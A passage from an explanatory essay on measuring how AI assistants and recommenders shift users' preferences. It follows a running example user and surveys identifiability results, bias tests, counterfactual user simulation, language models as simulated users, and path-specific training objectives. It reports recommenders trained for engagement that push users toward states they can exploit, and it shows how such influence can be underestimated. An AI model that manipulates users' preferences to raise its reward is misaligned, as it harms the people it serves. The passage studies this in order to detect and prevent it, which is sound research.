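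Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never reverses that. The expected squared error in the inferred preferences is then at most 2/c times the average mismatch between the assumed and actual behaviour, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the mismatch halves this limit on the error. Their experiments, which included people playing a spacecraft-landing game, fitted this pattern. But they assume that the data would identify one set of preferences if the model were right, so their result does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

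Keeping several explanations open is safer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a method that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together and gives each combination a probability. A few actions often fit several combinations, in which case the method returns a range of explanations similar to those people offer for the same behaviour. The probabilities still depend on which biases the researchers included.

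Even a complete account of someone's beliefs can be too little to determine their preferences from their feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses the term "ambiguity" for the remaining differences in what a person might value that would not change their feedback. If Nora is certain that nobody at the company reads her conversations, her ratings don't show how much she would mind if someone did.

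### Finding out what one likes

Nora may also have been discovering a preference. She had never confided in a machine before January, and perhaps it took her months to learn that typing suits her better than talking. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer from the choices alone of someone who is still learning what they prefer.

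The answer depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best but, in general, not by how much. For example, if the person ends up always choosing the assistant, the observer can tell that they value it more than the friend, but the friend could be a close second or a distant one. If instead the person follows the logit rule and their estimates settle on the true values, they keep choosing the less valued option now and then, and the observer can calculate the difference in value from how often they choose each. An 80/20 split, for instance, corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 in the formula above. This matters because the natural shifts reward depends on how much a person would value a session, not only on whether they would choose it.

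Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the true preference stays fixed while the person learns about it. If Nora's taste is also changing, their method attributes that change to learning.

### A biased user who looks like an unbiased one

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that some biases cannot be detected in what people choose. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly between options that succeed at different rates. The user doesn't know the rates but learns from experience, and chooses by a rule called Thompson sampling. At each step, they draw a plausible rate for each option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest draw.

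Suppose that a conversation with the assistant really helps Nora 80 per cent of the time and a conversation with her friend 40 per cent of the time. Nora misjudges some of them. When a conversation has helped, she perceives this 75 per cent of the time, and when it hasn't, she thinks that it has 25 per cent of the time. The rates she perceives are therefore

assistant: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

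friend: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45

Ines, by contrast, judges every conversation correctly, but her assistant helps 65 per cent of the time and her friend 45 per cent. If the two women start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to begin with the assistant. If they do, each has a 65 per cent chance of thinking that it helped, so their beliefs are equally likely to change in the same way. The same holds for every later choice, so any sequence of choices, however long, is exactly as likely from Nora as from Ines.

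An observer who sees only the choices can therefore do no better than chance at telling which woman is biased. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, several statistical classifiers and a small language model that read the sequences were each right about 50 per cent of the time.

Nora and Ines both come to favour the option that really is better for them. A worse bias can reverse this. If Nora perceived only 30 per cent of successes as successes, but also perceived 80 per cent of failures as successes, the assistant would seem to help 40 per cent of the time and her friend 60 per cent. She would come to favour her friend, just as someone whose friend really was more helpful would.

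The proof applies to an observer who sees only actions. If the company knew that the assistant really helps Nora 80 per cent of the time, it could rule out that she is in Ines's position. In the simulations, an observer who saw the actual outcomes learned which kind of user it was watching. A navigation app might have such data, because it can record when people arrive. The main evidence of whether a personal conversation helped is usually the user's own report, which depends on the same perception.

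### Forcing failures

Biechy and colleagues also have a positive result for confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the user already believes. The user recognizes every success, but the more confident they are in an option, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. This can trap them permanently in a worse option. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

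To detect the bias, the observer makes the user choose the favoured option several times in a row and makes it fail every time. An unbiased user learns that the option no longer works and stops choosing it once free to do so. A biased user perceives most of the failures as successes, becomes even more confident, and keeps choosing it. The researchers prove that, if the user is confident enough at the start, a long enough run of failures lets the observer tell the two types apart as reliably as desired.

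In one case, their guarantee required 260 failures, but in simulation 16 were enough to classify users with 95 per cent accuracy. A gentler version lets users choose freely and makes the option fail only when they pick it. This version took 27 rounds, and an unbiased user experienced about 10 failures on average.

That simulation assumed an extreme bias. Its published settings imply that a biased user would at first notice only about one failure in 3,600. With a weaker bias, under which the user would at first notice about one in nine, the forced version needed 24 rounds to reach an accuracy that the gentler version had not reached after 600.

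The test can also miss fixed biases like Nora's. Suppose she still overlooks a quarter of the successes but recognizes every failure. Her perceived rates are then 0.6 and 0.3, which are the true rates of her unbiased counterpart. Both would recognize every forced failure, so the test could not distinguish them. In the original example, where Nora takes 25 per cent of failures for successes, she would perceive about 4 successes in 16 forced failures and Ines would perceive none. The equivalence therefore no longer holds, but the theorem does not show how well an observer could tell them apart.

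It is an open question whether watching a user's choices is enough to detect confirmation bias, because the proof that watching is useless covers only fixed biases. Data on many users in the same environment might also help by revealing the true success rates, but only if researchers can limit how much those rates vary from person to person.

Few people would accept such a test from an assistant they confide in. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use and argue that nobody should fabricate outcomes. The test could also make Nora's path harder to estimate, because 16 useless replies about her marriage could change the preference the researchers want to measure.

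### Separating stable tastes from passing ones

A related problem in recommender systems is separating lasting preferences from those that depend on circumstances. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) call this problem preference entanglement in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*. Their model predicts what a user will choose by combining a stable part of the user's preferences with a part that varies with an unobserved environment, such as the user's mood or surroundings.

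Suppose Nora's inclination to open the assistant is s + e, where s = 2 is her stable taste and e is her loneliness that evening, which is 0 on a calm night and 3 on a bad one. Her inclination is then 2 or 5. Another model could call the whole sum her stable taste, keep e as a separate number, and ignore e when predicting. It would also give 2 and 5, but its "stable taste" would rise and fall with her loneliness. Both models always predict the same choices, so no amount of data can show which is right. The environment is just as poorly determined, because one can relabel its values and adjust the rest of the model to match.

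Wang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by making two assumptions: the environment follows a probability distribution from a particular family, and its effect on preferences follows a polynomial. The distribution's parameters and the polynomial's coefficients both depend on recorded facts about the user. If these assumptions hold, users' circumstances vary enough, and the link from preferences to choices is suitably regular, the data determine the part that varies, apart from the order and scale of its components.

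The resulting recommender ranked items better than 13 others on three datasets, by up to 25.6 per cent. But this does not show that it separated the two parts correctly, since a model that mixes them can make identical predictions. Even a correct separation would not reveal causes. Nora's loneliness belongs to the part that varies, whether it comes from her friend's move or from months with the assistant.

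### Asking people

Asking Nora what she prefers can create the preference she reports. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference on the spot. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Their answers also depend on the wording and order of the questions, and on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

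Choosing can itself change what people like. They tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Nora may never have thought of her friend and the assistant as alternatives until she had to choose between them in a survey. If she picked the assistant almost at random in January, that answer could influence what she does in February.

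Giving everyone the same survey may not solve this. Suppose the question raises ratings by 1 point among people who use the assistant, because it reminds them of good conversations, but has no effect on people who have never used it. A true difference of 3 points between the groups would then appear as 4.

People may also reinterpret the scale between surveys. Researchers who study quality of life call this response shift. A patient who has lived with severe pain may later rate moderate pain lower than before, because "severe" now means something worse. In January, Nora might have taken a 10 to mean asking the assistant about a quarrel at work. By June, she might reserve 10 for telling it things she has never told anyone. The same preference would then get a lower rating in June, and a real increase could go unnoticed.

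Random assignment does not remove response shift, because using the assistant may change how people interpret the rating scale. If people who have used it for six months understand "strongly prefer" differently from people who have never used it, the difference between the groups' average ratings combines any change in preference with the change in how they understand the phrase.

In June, Nora could rate her January preference again by her present standards. If she answered 2 in January but now says it should have been 3, then 1 point of the 5-point rise from 2 to 7 may come from a change in how she uses the scale. But she may also misremember January, or adjust her answer to fit a story about how she has changed. Another check is to have her rate the same fictional person each time, such as someone who tells an assistant about work but phones a sister about family troubles. If her rating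 of that person changes, her use of the scale probably has too, assuming she judges the fictional person by the standards she applies to herself.

### Checks for each kind of error

| Possible error | A check that can expose it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a change in options for a change in preference | Record which options were available, and observe choices when both are easy to reach | An arranged meeting may revive the friendship |
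| Taking a false belief for a preference | Ask Nora how often her friend answers, compare this with phone records, and tell her the result | She may not believe the figure |
| Assuming the wrong kind of reasoning | Fit several choice models and test their predictions in new situations | Some models may agree there too |
| Overlooking distorted perception | Record outcomes without relying on her reports | Comfort is hard to measure independently |
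| Taking a passing mood for a stable taste | Refit the model under different restrictions and see whether the separation changes | All the restrictions may be wrong |
| Creating a preference by asking about it | Ask a randomly chosen group only at the end | This gives an average effect of asking, not the effect on Nora |
| Overlooking a change in the scale | Repeat the same fictional cases in every survey | She may judge herself by other standards |

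Some of these checks could change Nora's preferences, so researchers should begin with those that only require records. In the example at the start, phone records showing that her friend still answers 85 per cent of calls would rule out a change in options. The researchers could then tell Nora that her friend answers as often as before. If she went back to taking 20 per cent of her problems to the assistant, a false belief would be the most likely explanation for the rise. If she believed them and stayed at 80 per cent, a changed preference would become more plausible, although she might also be opening the assistant out of habit.

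## Simulating the alternative path with a model of the user

A company that has Nora's record and a choice model could try to simulate her missing six months. It would estimate her preferences before she installed the assistant, learn from many users' records how preferences respond to a system's actions, and run the model forward from her starting point with the baseline policy in place of the assistant. Carroll and colleagues made the fullest attempt at this in their 2022 paper on recommenders. Most of the difficulties they met would also affect an assistant.

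### Learning how preferences move

In the model, a user's preferences at step t are a list of numbers, u_t. An item with features x is worth u_tᵀx to that user, which is higher the better the item matches the preferences. The preferences are part of a larger internal state, z_t, which also includes anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the user expects the feed to show next. Nobody observes this state. At each step the recommender shows a selection of items s_t, the user picks one, and the state changes with probabilities P(z_{t+1} | z_t, s_t). This is a hidden Markov model in which the recommender's choices affect how the state changes.

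A choice model connects the hidden preferences to the recorded choices. Carroll and colleagues use a version of the logit rule:

P(x | s, u) ∝ (share of x in the selection) · e^(β·uᵀx)

The number β sets how reliably users pick what they value most. The researchers assume this choice rule and argue that some such assumption is nearly unavoidable. An established algorithm can learn a choice rule and how a hidden state changes at the same time, but it needs to be told how many dimensions the state has, and nobody knows that for a person. Earlier simulations of preference change assumed more, because their designers specified the whole process by which preferences change.

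Carroll and colleagues leave that process to a neural network. From a user's history, the network produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, and the choice model turns this into a prediction of the next choice:

P(next choice | history) = Σ_u P(next choice | u) · P(u | history)

Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. No preference ever appears in the training data.

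The researchers acknowledge that different distributions over preferences can produce the same distribution over choices, so the data may not identify the right one. If Nora is equally likely to turn to the assistant or to her friend tonight, she may be indifferent between them, or she may strongly prefer one, with each equally likely to be the one she prefers. This caused little trouble in the experiments because the researchers had the network represent preferences as a blend of a few bell-shaped curves, which suited the simulated users but may not suit real ones.

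### Returning to the starting point

To forecast what a new recommender would do, the simulation draws a selection from it, draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the user's history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each later step. If the runs begin today, though, they begin with users whom the old recommender has already changed. To estimate how a user would have developed under another policy from the beginning, Carroll and colleagues first use later behaviour to infer the initial state. If they knew the process of change, the calculation would be

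P(z_t under π′ | record) = Σ_{z_0} P(z_t under π′ | z_0) · P(z_0 | record)

The last factor is the probability of each starting state, given everything the user did afterwards. For example, if Nora rang her friend almost every evening in her first weeks with the assistant, she probably preferred the friend when she installed it. The second-to-last factor is the probability that someone who began in a given starting state would be in state z_t under the other policy, π′.

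Nobody knows how preferences change, so one network estimates users' initial preferences from their later choices, and another learns to reconstruct their actual histories from those estimates. The second network can then run with π′ in place of the real recommender. The estimates leave out everything in a user's initial state except preferences. If Nora was already worried about her marriage when she installed the assistant, the simulation would start her without that worry unless it showed in her preferences.

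The main experiments used only part of this procedure. The baseline was a random feed that always showed the same even mixture, so the researchers could train the network to output preferences under it without simulating any choices. In a separate check, they gave the network each user's estimated starting point and compared its predictions with that user's true path under the random feed. The network did somewhat worse than in their other tests, which they attributed to the rough estimates of initial preferences and to the change of policy.

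### How well it worked on simulated users

A test requires users whose true preferences the researchers know, so Carroll and colleagues simulated them. The users' preferences were directions on a circle and moved by a rule adapted from a theory of chosen preferences by the economist B. Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. Under this rule, people tend to adopt preferences that will serve them well given what they expect to be on offer. A simulated user values a possible next preference u′ at

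V(u′) = average of [0.9 · (item's value by present preferences) + 0.1 · (item's value by u′)]

over the items the user expects, and is more likely to adopt preferences with a higher V. Someone whose feed is full of football gains a little by coming to like football. The researchers also made users choose more consistently when their preferences lay near 80 or 270 degrees. A recommender can earn more engagement from consistent users, which gave it a reason to push people there.

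They generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained the networks on 7,500 of them. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random among feeds that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed the even mixture 80 per cent of the time. The networks then had to simulate a baseline policy that always showed the even mixture. This policy was missing from the data, but a very similar one had produced half of the histories.

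The network's forecast of how 1,000 users would drift on average under the random feed closely resembled the true average drift. When the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice model, its predictions of preferences got only slightly worse. Its predictions of choices also got worse, which is useful because a company could observe those errors.

Scoring recommenders was harder. Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some recommenders to maximize engagement over the whole horizon. They trained others with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences and from natural preference shifts, which are the changes that occur under the random feed. They trained each kind once on the true simulated users and once on the learned model of them. The natural-shift score in the table is the total value of the items users chose, judged by the preferences they would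 have had under the random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement: true | Engagement: estimated | Natural-shift score: true | Natural-shift score: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 7.49 | 5.58 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 5.28 | 5.42 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| No penalty, trained on learned model | 6.40 | 6.49 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalty, trained on learned model | 5.48 | 5.78 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

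Both penalized recommenders scored higher than both unpenalized ones under the learned model, which is the comparison a company needs to choose between the two kinds. The learned model reversed the order of the two penalized ones, but their true scores differ by only 0.14. Training on the learned model worked nearly as well as training on the true users, at least with the penalty.

The sizes were much less accurate. For the first recommender, the true score of −1.09 means that users on their natural path would on balance have disliked what users chose under the recommender, while the estimate of 2.05 implies that they would have liked it. The distance from the random-feed path is engagement minus the natural-shift score. This recommender's true distance was 8.6 points, but the estimate was 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53, so the model underestimated the influence by more than half. For the penalized version,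 the model overestimated the distance, at 1.54 against a true 0.71.

These errors make the most manipulative recommender look milder than it is and the most careful one look worse. Based on the estimate, a regulator who allowed at most 4 points of influence would have approved the most manipulative recommender. Its influence was probably underestimated because it drives users into states that few of the training histories reached. Carroll and colleagues warn that their method can perform worse when a new policy differs greatly from those in the data. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers gave the network the form of choice rule that the simulated users followed.

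### Fresh shocks and the shocks that happened

The roll-forward also doesn't compute the individual counterfactual Nora would ask about. Pearl's recipe for that is to infer the noise terms from what happened, change the action, and recompute with the same noise. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine-learning textbook, defines a counterfactual in a structural causal model by these steps. A path has a noise term for every week, and the recipe keeps all of them. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes this as sharing background conditions between the actual world and the imagined one. The roll-forward keeps only the starting point and draws new noise for every later step.

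In a ten-week version of Nora's story, she loses her job in week three and her friend stays put. Her rating starts at 2. Each week with the assistant adds 0.3, and losing a job adds 2 because she would rather tell a machine about it than a friend. She ends at 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. The assistant has no effect on who loses a job, and 5 per cent of people lose theirs in any ten weeks.

Pearl's first step is to identify the job loss in week three. The second is to remove the assistant, and the third is to recompute her path with the job loss still in it. This gives 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, so the assistant's effect on her is 3 points.

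The roll-forward starts her at 2, removes the assistant and includes the job loss in 5 per cent of runs. Runs with the job loss end at 4 and the rest end at 2, so the average is 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.1. Subtracting 2.1 from her actual 7 would attribute 4.9 points to the assistant, but 1.9 of those points came from the job loss.

Comparing two simulations avoids that mistake. The average is 5.1 with the assistant and 2.1 without it. The difference of 3 is right for Nora, but only because the assistant adds the same amount to everyone. Suppose instead that over ten weeks it adds 2 points for people who keep their jobs and 3 for people who lose them. The two simulations then differ by 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05 points, while the effect on Nora, who lost her job, is still 3. The 2.05 is a forecast for people who started where she did, most of whom kept their jobs.

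Researchers who build video models of traffic make the same distinction. Suppose a recording shows a car going straight on at a junction, and the question is what would have happened if it had turned. A model can take the recording up to the junction, add the turn and generate a plausible continuation. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) calls this direct prediction and writes it p(Y | H, a′), where H is the history and a′ the alternative action. The counterfactual, p(Y_{a′} | H, F⁺), also depends on F⁺, the continuation that really happened, which is used to infer what the other drivers did so that they do the same in the new continuation. The method of Carroll and colleagues lies between the two because it uses what Nora did after installing the assistant, but only to work out what her preferences were at the start.

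A company can simulate Nora's own path more closely when it has records of outside events. If it knows that she lost her job in week three, it can include the loss in that week of every run, unless the assistant helped cause it, for example by encouraging her to resign.

Unrecorded shocks are harder to handle because researchers have to infer them from her behaviour, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the answers depend strongly on how the model represents noise. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) use a simulation of sepsis treatment to infer the noise behind each patient's recorded course, then replay that course with the same noise under a new treatment policy. Doctors can then review the cases in which the new policy would have made the most difference. The method assumes a particular form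 for the noise, and another form could give the same forecasts but different replays.

The noise terms don't have to match anything real in detail. Chen and Du prove that two models agree on every counterfactual if their noise terms correspond and have the same probabilities and effects. A model of Nora could therefore call her job loss "shock 17", but it would still have to represent correctly how shock 17 affects her with and without the assistant.

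### Different psychologies, the same record

Even forecasts of average preferences depend on why preferences change. If all the records come from people who used the assistant, several explanations may fit the records equally well but lead to different predictions of how preferences would have changed without it.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) describes three psychological effects that could operate in recommender systems. Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often. The paper cites research on advertising and audiovisual content in which each additional exposure raised liking by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Under operant conditioning, people repeat what has rewarded them. Under hedonic adaptation, they get used to a pleasure and enjoy it less. Nora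 may also have been learning what suits her, or choosing her preferences in Bernheim's sense.

Nora's monthly rating could follow one of three rules. Under a habit rule, it moves halfway towards 6 in each month with the assistant and halfway back towards 2 in each month without it. Under a learning rule, each month of use moves her estimate of the assistant's worth halfway towards its true worth of 6, and her estimate stays the same when she stops using it. Under a drift rule, she is growing apart from her friend, and her rating moves halfway towards 6 each month whether or not she has the assistant.

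| Nora's rating | Habit | Learning | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After one month with the assistant | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| After three months | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| After six months | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Three months later, if the company withdraws it | 2.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| After six months, had she never had it | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

All three rules (habit, learning and drift) produce the same record with the assistant. Training a network on such records alone would not favour any of the rules, so its forecast for a world without the assistant would depend on incidental features of its design. Withdrawing the assistant after six months would show whether habit was the rule, but it would barely separate learning from drift, even though the assistant caused the whole change under learning and none of it under drift. Researchers need data on people who never had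 the assistant to tell these two apart.

Chosen preferences can also produce the same record, and how they change after the assistant is withdrawn depends on what Nora expects. If the company says the assistant will be back in two weeks, she has little reason to change. If it is gone for good, she will be better off preferring her friend. Satiation, the everyday form of hedonic adaptation, predicts a recovery. If her rating had slipped from 7 to 6 because she was tired of the assistant, a break would raise it again, but if she had discovered that the assistant's advice was poor, it would stay at 6.

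Measurements of how preferences change in ordinary life could help set the amount of drift in the simulation. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, had 160 people rate 52 everyday preferences in seven surveys over 13 weeks. Participants also named an experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. The comparison has no group without an event, so some of this movement may be because people often answer the same question differently the second time. The result still suggests that a baseline path with no drift would be wrong for many people.

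### Language models as simulated users

Many researchers now ask a language model to play the user instead of training a network on users' choices. They describe a person to the model, let it talk to an assistant for some simulated weeks, and ask it for a rating at the end. They can do this under any policy, including one that no real person has encountered. The results are meaningful only if simulated people change as real people do.

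In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this for individual people. They asked 391 people in Britain to rate their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, on a five-point scale. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. For each participant, the researchers gave six language models the same comments and a description of that person's demographics and personality.

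When the models were also given the person's first answer, five of the six showed no systematic bias in either direction. Their predictions of the second answer were still off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. The models predicted changes more often than people made them, but the predicted changes were smaller. Without the first answers, the models failed to predict the second ones, and descriptions of demographics and personality did not consistently help.

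The dependence on real first answers is a serious problem for a simulation of many months, because from the second round onwards the model starts from its own earlier output. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting risk "simulation drift". A language model that played Nora would start from her real answers in January and from invented ones from February on.

Simulated effects may also be too small. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) gave 34 language models the same generated diaries of 300 fictional employees over six working days and had them rate states such as engagement and trust. In about 73 per cent of the relationships tested, the ratings changed with daily events in the direction found in research on people. But the within-person correlations were about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in published studies of people, and larger models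 did no better. All the models rated the same diaries, so the correlations may be weak partly because of how the diaries conveyed events. If the result carries over to assistants, a simulation would often get the direction of an effect right but make the effect look negligible.

Simulated people can also change too little over months and too much between repeated answers to the same question. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), real users' interests drifted at a rate of 0.63 over three months and synthetic users' at 0.17, though the two datasets recorded different kinds of activity. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports the opposite fault in surveys. Real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides in 8.1 per cent of cases. Respondents simulated on one model with the usual methods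 switched in 15 to 18 per cent, although nothing had happened to them in between. A new method reduced this to 7.4 per cent, so this fault seems fixable.

Simulated people may also be persuaded by different things than real people are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models with posters in an online forum who had confirmed which replies changed their views. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. An assistant that influences Nora mainly through sympathy would therefore probably seem less influential in simulation than it is.

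Giving the simulated person an explicit hidden state, as Carroll and colleagues did, appears to help. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener that carries a numerical belief from one message to the next. The listener scored 81 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary language models. But it models belief change during a conversation, and there is little evidence on what remains weeks later, partly because experiments on people often stop too soon. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied belief change in 1,035 people who talked to language models, but measured it only straight after the conversation.

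More capable models may not solve the problem quickly. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict people's answers to the 2019 round of a long-running American survey from the same people's answers since 1986. Accuracy on this task rose more slowly with scale than on most tasks simulating opinions or behaviour. The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the strongest current models.

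In *HorizonBench*, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both struggled to notice changes in users' preferences. Its questions concern simulated users who mention a life event that changed their preferences but don't state the new preference. On 200 questions with five options each, GPT-6 Astra answered 27 per cent correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58 per cent, even when Li and colleagues gave them only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these figures by 22 and 11 percentage points. In a separate check on 60 questions, the majority of three human annotators picked the intended new preference 87 per cent of the time.

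### When the simulated person changes with the treatment

A simulated experiment can go wrong even if the model plays each person convincingly. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe a language model that plays a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. If the coach is technical, the model may play him as a serious athlete, because athletes tend to be the ones who have such conversations. If the coach is more general, it may play him as someone less active. The simulated man can therefore differ between the two conditions even though both start from the same description.

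In the paper's notation, L is the description, X the person's full set of traits and A the treatment. A randomized trial averages outcomes over P(X | L), the same mix of people in both arms. A language model fills in the traits the description leaves out after reading about the treatment, so it averages over P(X | A, L), which can differ between arms. That difference confounds an experiment that looks perfectly controlled. For example, a model asked to play a woman of Nora's age with a companion-style assistant might make her lonelier from the outset than it would in a version without one, and the difference would look like an effect of the assistant.

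Lin and colleagues propose to detect this with questions whose answers the treatment cannot affect. For Nora, researchers could ask how many close friends she had at school. They then compare the answers in the two arms by the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ · Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

If 60 per cent of simulated Noras with the assistant answer "one or none" and 40 per cent of those without it do, the distance between the two sets of answers is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. With few runs, chance alone produces some distance. The two groups might also give the same answers to a question unrelated to loneliness, such as one about her blood group, even if they differed in most other ways.

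To reduce the drift, the researchers drew one of the simulated answers at random, added it to the description in both arms and ran the experiment again. This substantially reduced the bias when the added traits were directly relevant to the treatment and the outcome. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse.

### Testing a model on policies it has not seen

The easiest way to check a model of users is to hold out some of the choices they made under the existing system and see whether the model predicts them. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the model would predict choices under other policies. Nora's habit, learning and drift rules would all pass, and so would models that reproduce her choices but are wrong about her preferences.

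In a more relevant test, researchers fit the model to data from some policies, have it predict the effect of another, and compare the prediction with a randomized experiment on real users. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated shoppers with the results of an experiment on two recommendation policies at a large Asian shopping platform. Of the simulators they tested, the one they had trained on records of real shopping sessions came closest to the real effect.

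A simulator could match the result of a single experiment by luck. *AlignUSER* (2026) therefore uses 55 past experiments on a food platform and calculates the rank correlation between simulated and real results. *SimGym* (2026) checks predictions against changes to the design of online shops, leaving out cases in which a promotion or a price change happened at the same time. But a simulator can have a high correlation with real results and still get the size of the effects wrong. If it shrank every effect to 40 per cent of its true value, the correlation would be perfect. The model of Carroll and colleagues detected about that share of the unpenalized recommender's influence.

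These experiments measure clicks, page visits and items in a shopping cart. For Nora's question, a model would have to predict ratings over months. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) points out that small errors can grow when each step feeds the next. If a model overstates a preference's growth factor by 10 per cent each month, it overstates the preference by 77 per cent after six months. A good test would therefore run for as long as the forecast does. It would also use a policy at least as far from the training data as the baseline is. For an assistant, the baseline may be no assistant. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates users by modelling their psychology as a network, says its approach still needs to be checked against long-term records of real people.

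Even then, the test would have checked only the model's averages, and two models that passed it could still disagree about Nora herself.

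## Isolating effects that do not run through changed preferences

Designers who cannot reliably forecast how Nora's preferences would have changed without an assistant might settle for one that gains nothing by changing them. Farquhar and colleagues propose training such systems with a path-specific objective, which credits an action for what it achieves through some causal routes but not through a delicate state such as her preferences.

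### Scoring an action by preferences it did not change

Suppose Nora writes about a quarrel with her sister, and the assistant can send either practical advice or a companion-style reply. The advice is worth 5 points to her tonight and leaves her preference for the assistant at 4. The companion-style reply is worth 3 points tonight and raises her preference to 7. Her satisfaction over the rest of the month equals her preference. An assistant trained on the total gets 5 + 4 = 9 for the advice and 3 + 7 = 10 for the companion-style reply, so it learns to send the companion-style reply.

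If practical advice is the default action instead, the companion-style reply scores 3 + 4 = 7 under the path-specific objective, because the 4 is the preference Nora would have had after the advice. The advice still scores 9 and wins. Compared with the advice, the companion-style reply loses 2 points tonight and gains 3 through her changed preference, but the objective includes only the loss.

In symbols, a is the action being scored, ā is the default action, π is the policy that will choose later actions, and ε stands for all the noise terms. The objective is

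U_{π, a, Z_ā}(ε)

The innermost part, Z_ā, is the series of preferences Nora would have had if the assistant had taken the default action now. The whole expression is the total reward when the assistant takes action a and then follows π, but her preferences at every step are those in Z_ā. Everything else, such as whether the quarrel ends, responds to a. Both parts use the same noise terms, so the result concerns one particular person. For a single reward R that depends on her preference Z and on another variable S, the objective is

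R(S(a), Z(ā))

This is a nested counterfactual, because the answer to one "what if" question is used in another. It combines S after one action with Z after a different action, and Nora can experience only one of those actions.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments can identify effects that do not run through changed preferences over one step but not over more. In one step, a reply can change both Nora's trust in the assistant and her preference for it, but neither has time to affect the other. Over two steps, a reply in January can change her trust in February, which affects both her preference in March and how well the March conversations go.

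For example, let S be trust, which is high for half of people and low for the other half, whichever action the assistant takes. Preference Z copies trust, so people who trust the assistant come to prefer it. The reward is 1 if trust and preference match and 0 otherwise. In one model, the action leaves each person's trust as it would have been under the default, while in the other it reverses everyone's trust.

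| Model | Trust under the default | Trust under the action | Preference under the default | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action leaves trust alone | High | High | For the assistant | 1 |
| Action leaves trust alone | Low | Low | For the friend | 1 |
| Action reverses trust | High | Low | For the assistant | 0 |
| Action reverses trust | Low | High | For the friend | 0 |

The objective is 1 for everyone in the first model and 0 for everyone in the second, yet every experiment gives the same results in both. Whether researchers impose the action or the default, half of people have high trust, everyone's preference matches their trust, and everyone's reward is 1. If researchers could also set people's preferences directly, half of people would have a preference that matches their trust, and the average reward would be 0.5. If they set trust instead, preference would follow it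 and the reward would be 1.

The two models differ only in how they pair each person's two values of trust, and no experiment shows that pairing. Mixtures of the two models would fit the results equally well, so the average score could be anything from 0 to 1.

The problem would disappear if trust and preference each added a fixed amount to the reward. With a reward of S + Z, where S and Z are each 1 or 0, the average score would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in both models, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how the values pair up. The quarrel example worked this way. But how much a person values an evening with the assistant usually depends on whether they prefer it, and then the pairing affects the average.

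### The recanting-witness criterion

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give a general test. The designers first decide which causal routes from the action to the outcome count and which they block. A variable W, other than the action itself, is a recanting witness if

- an unblocked route leads from the action to W,
- an unblocked route leads from W to the outcome, and
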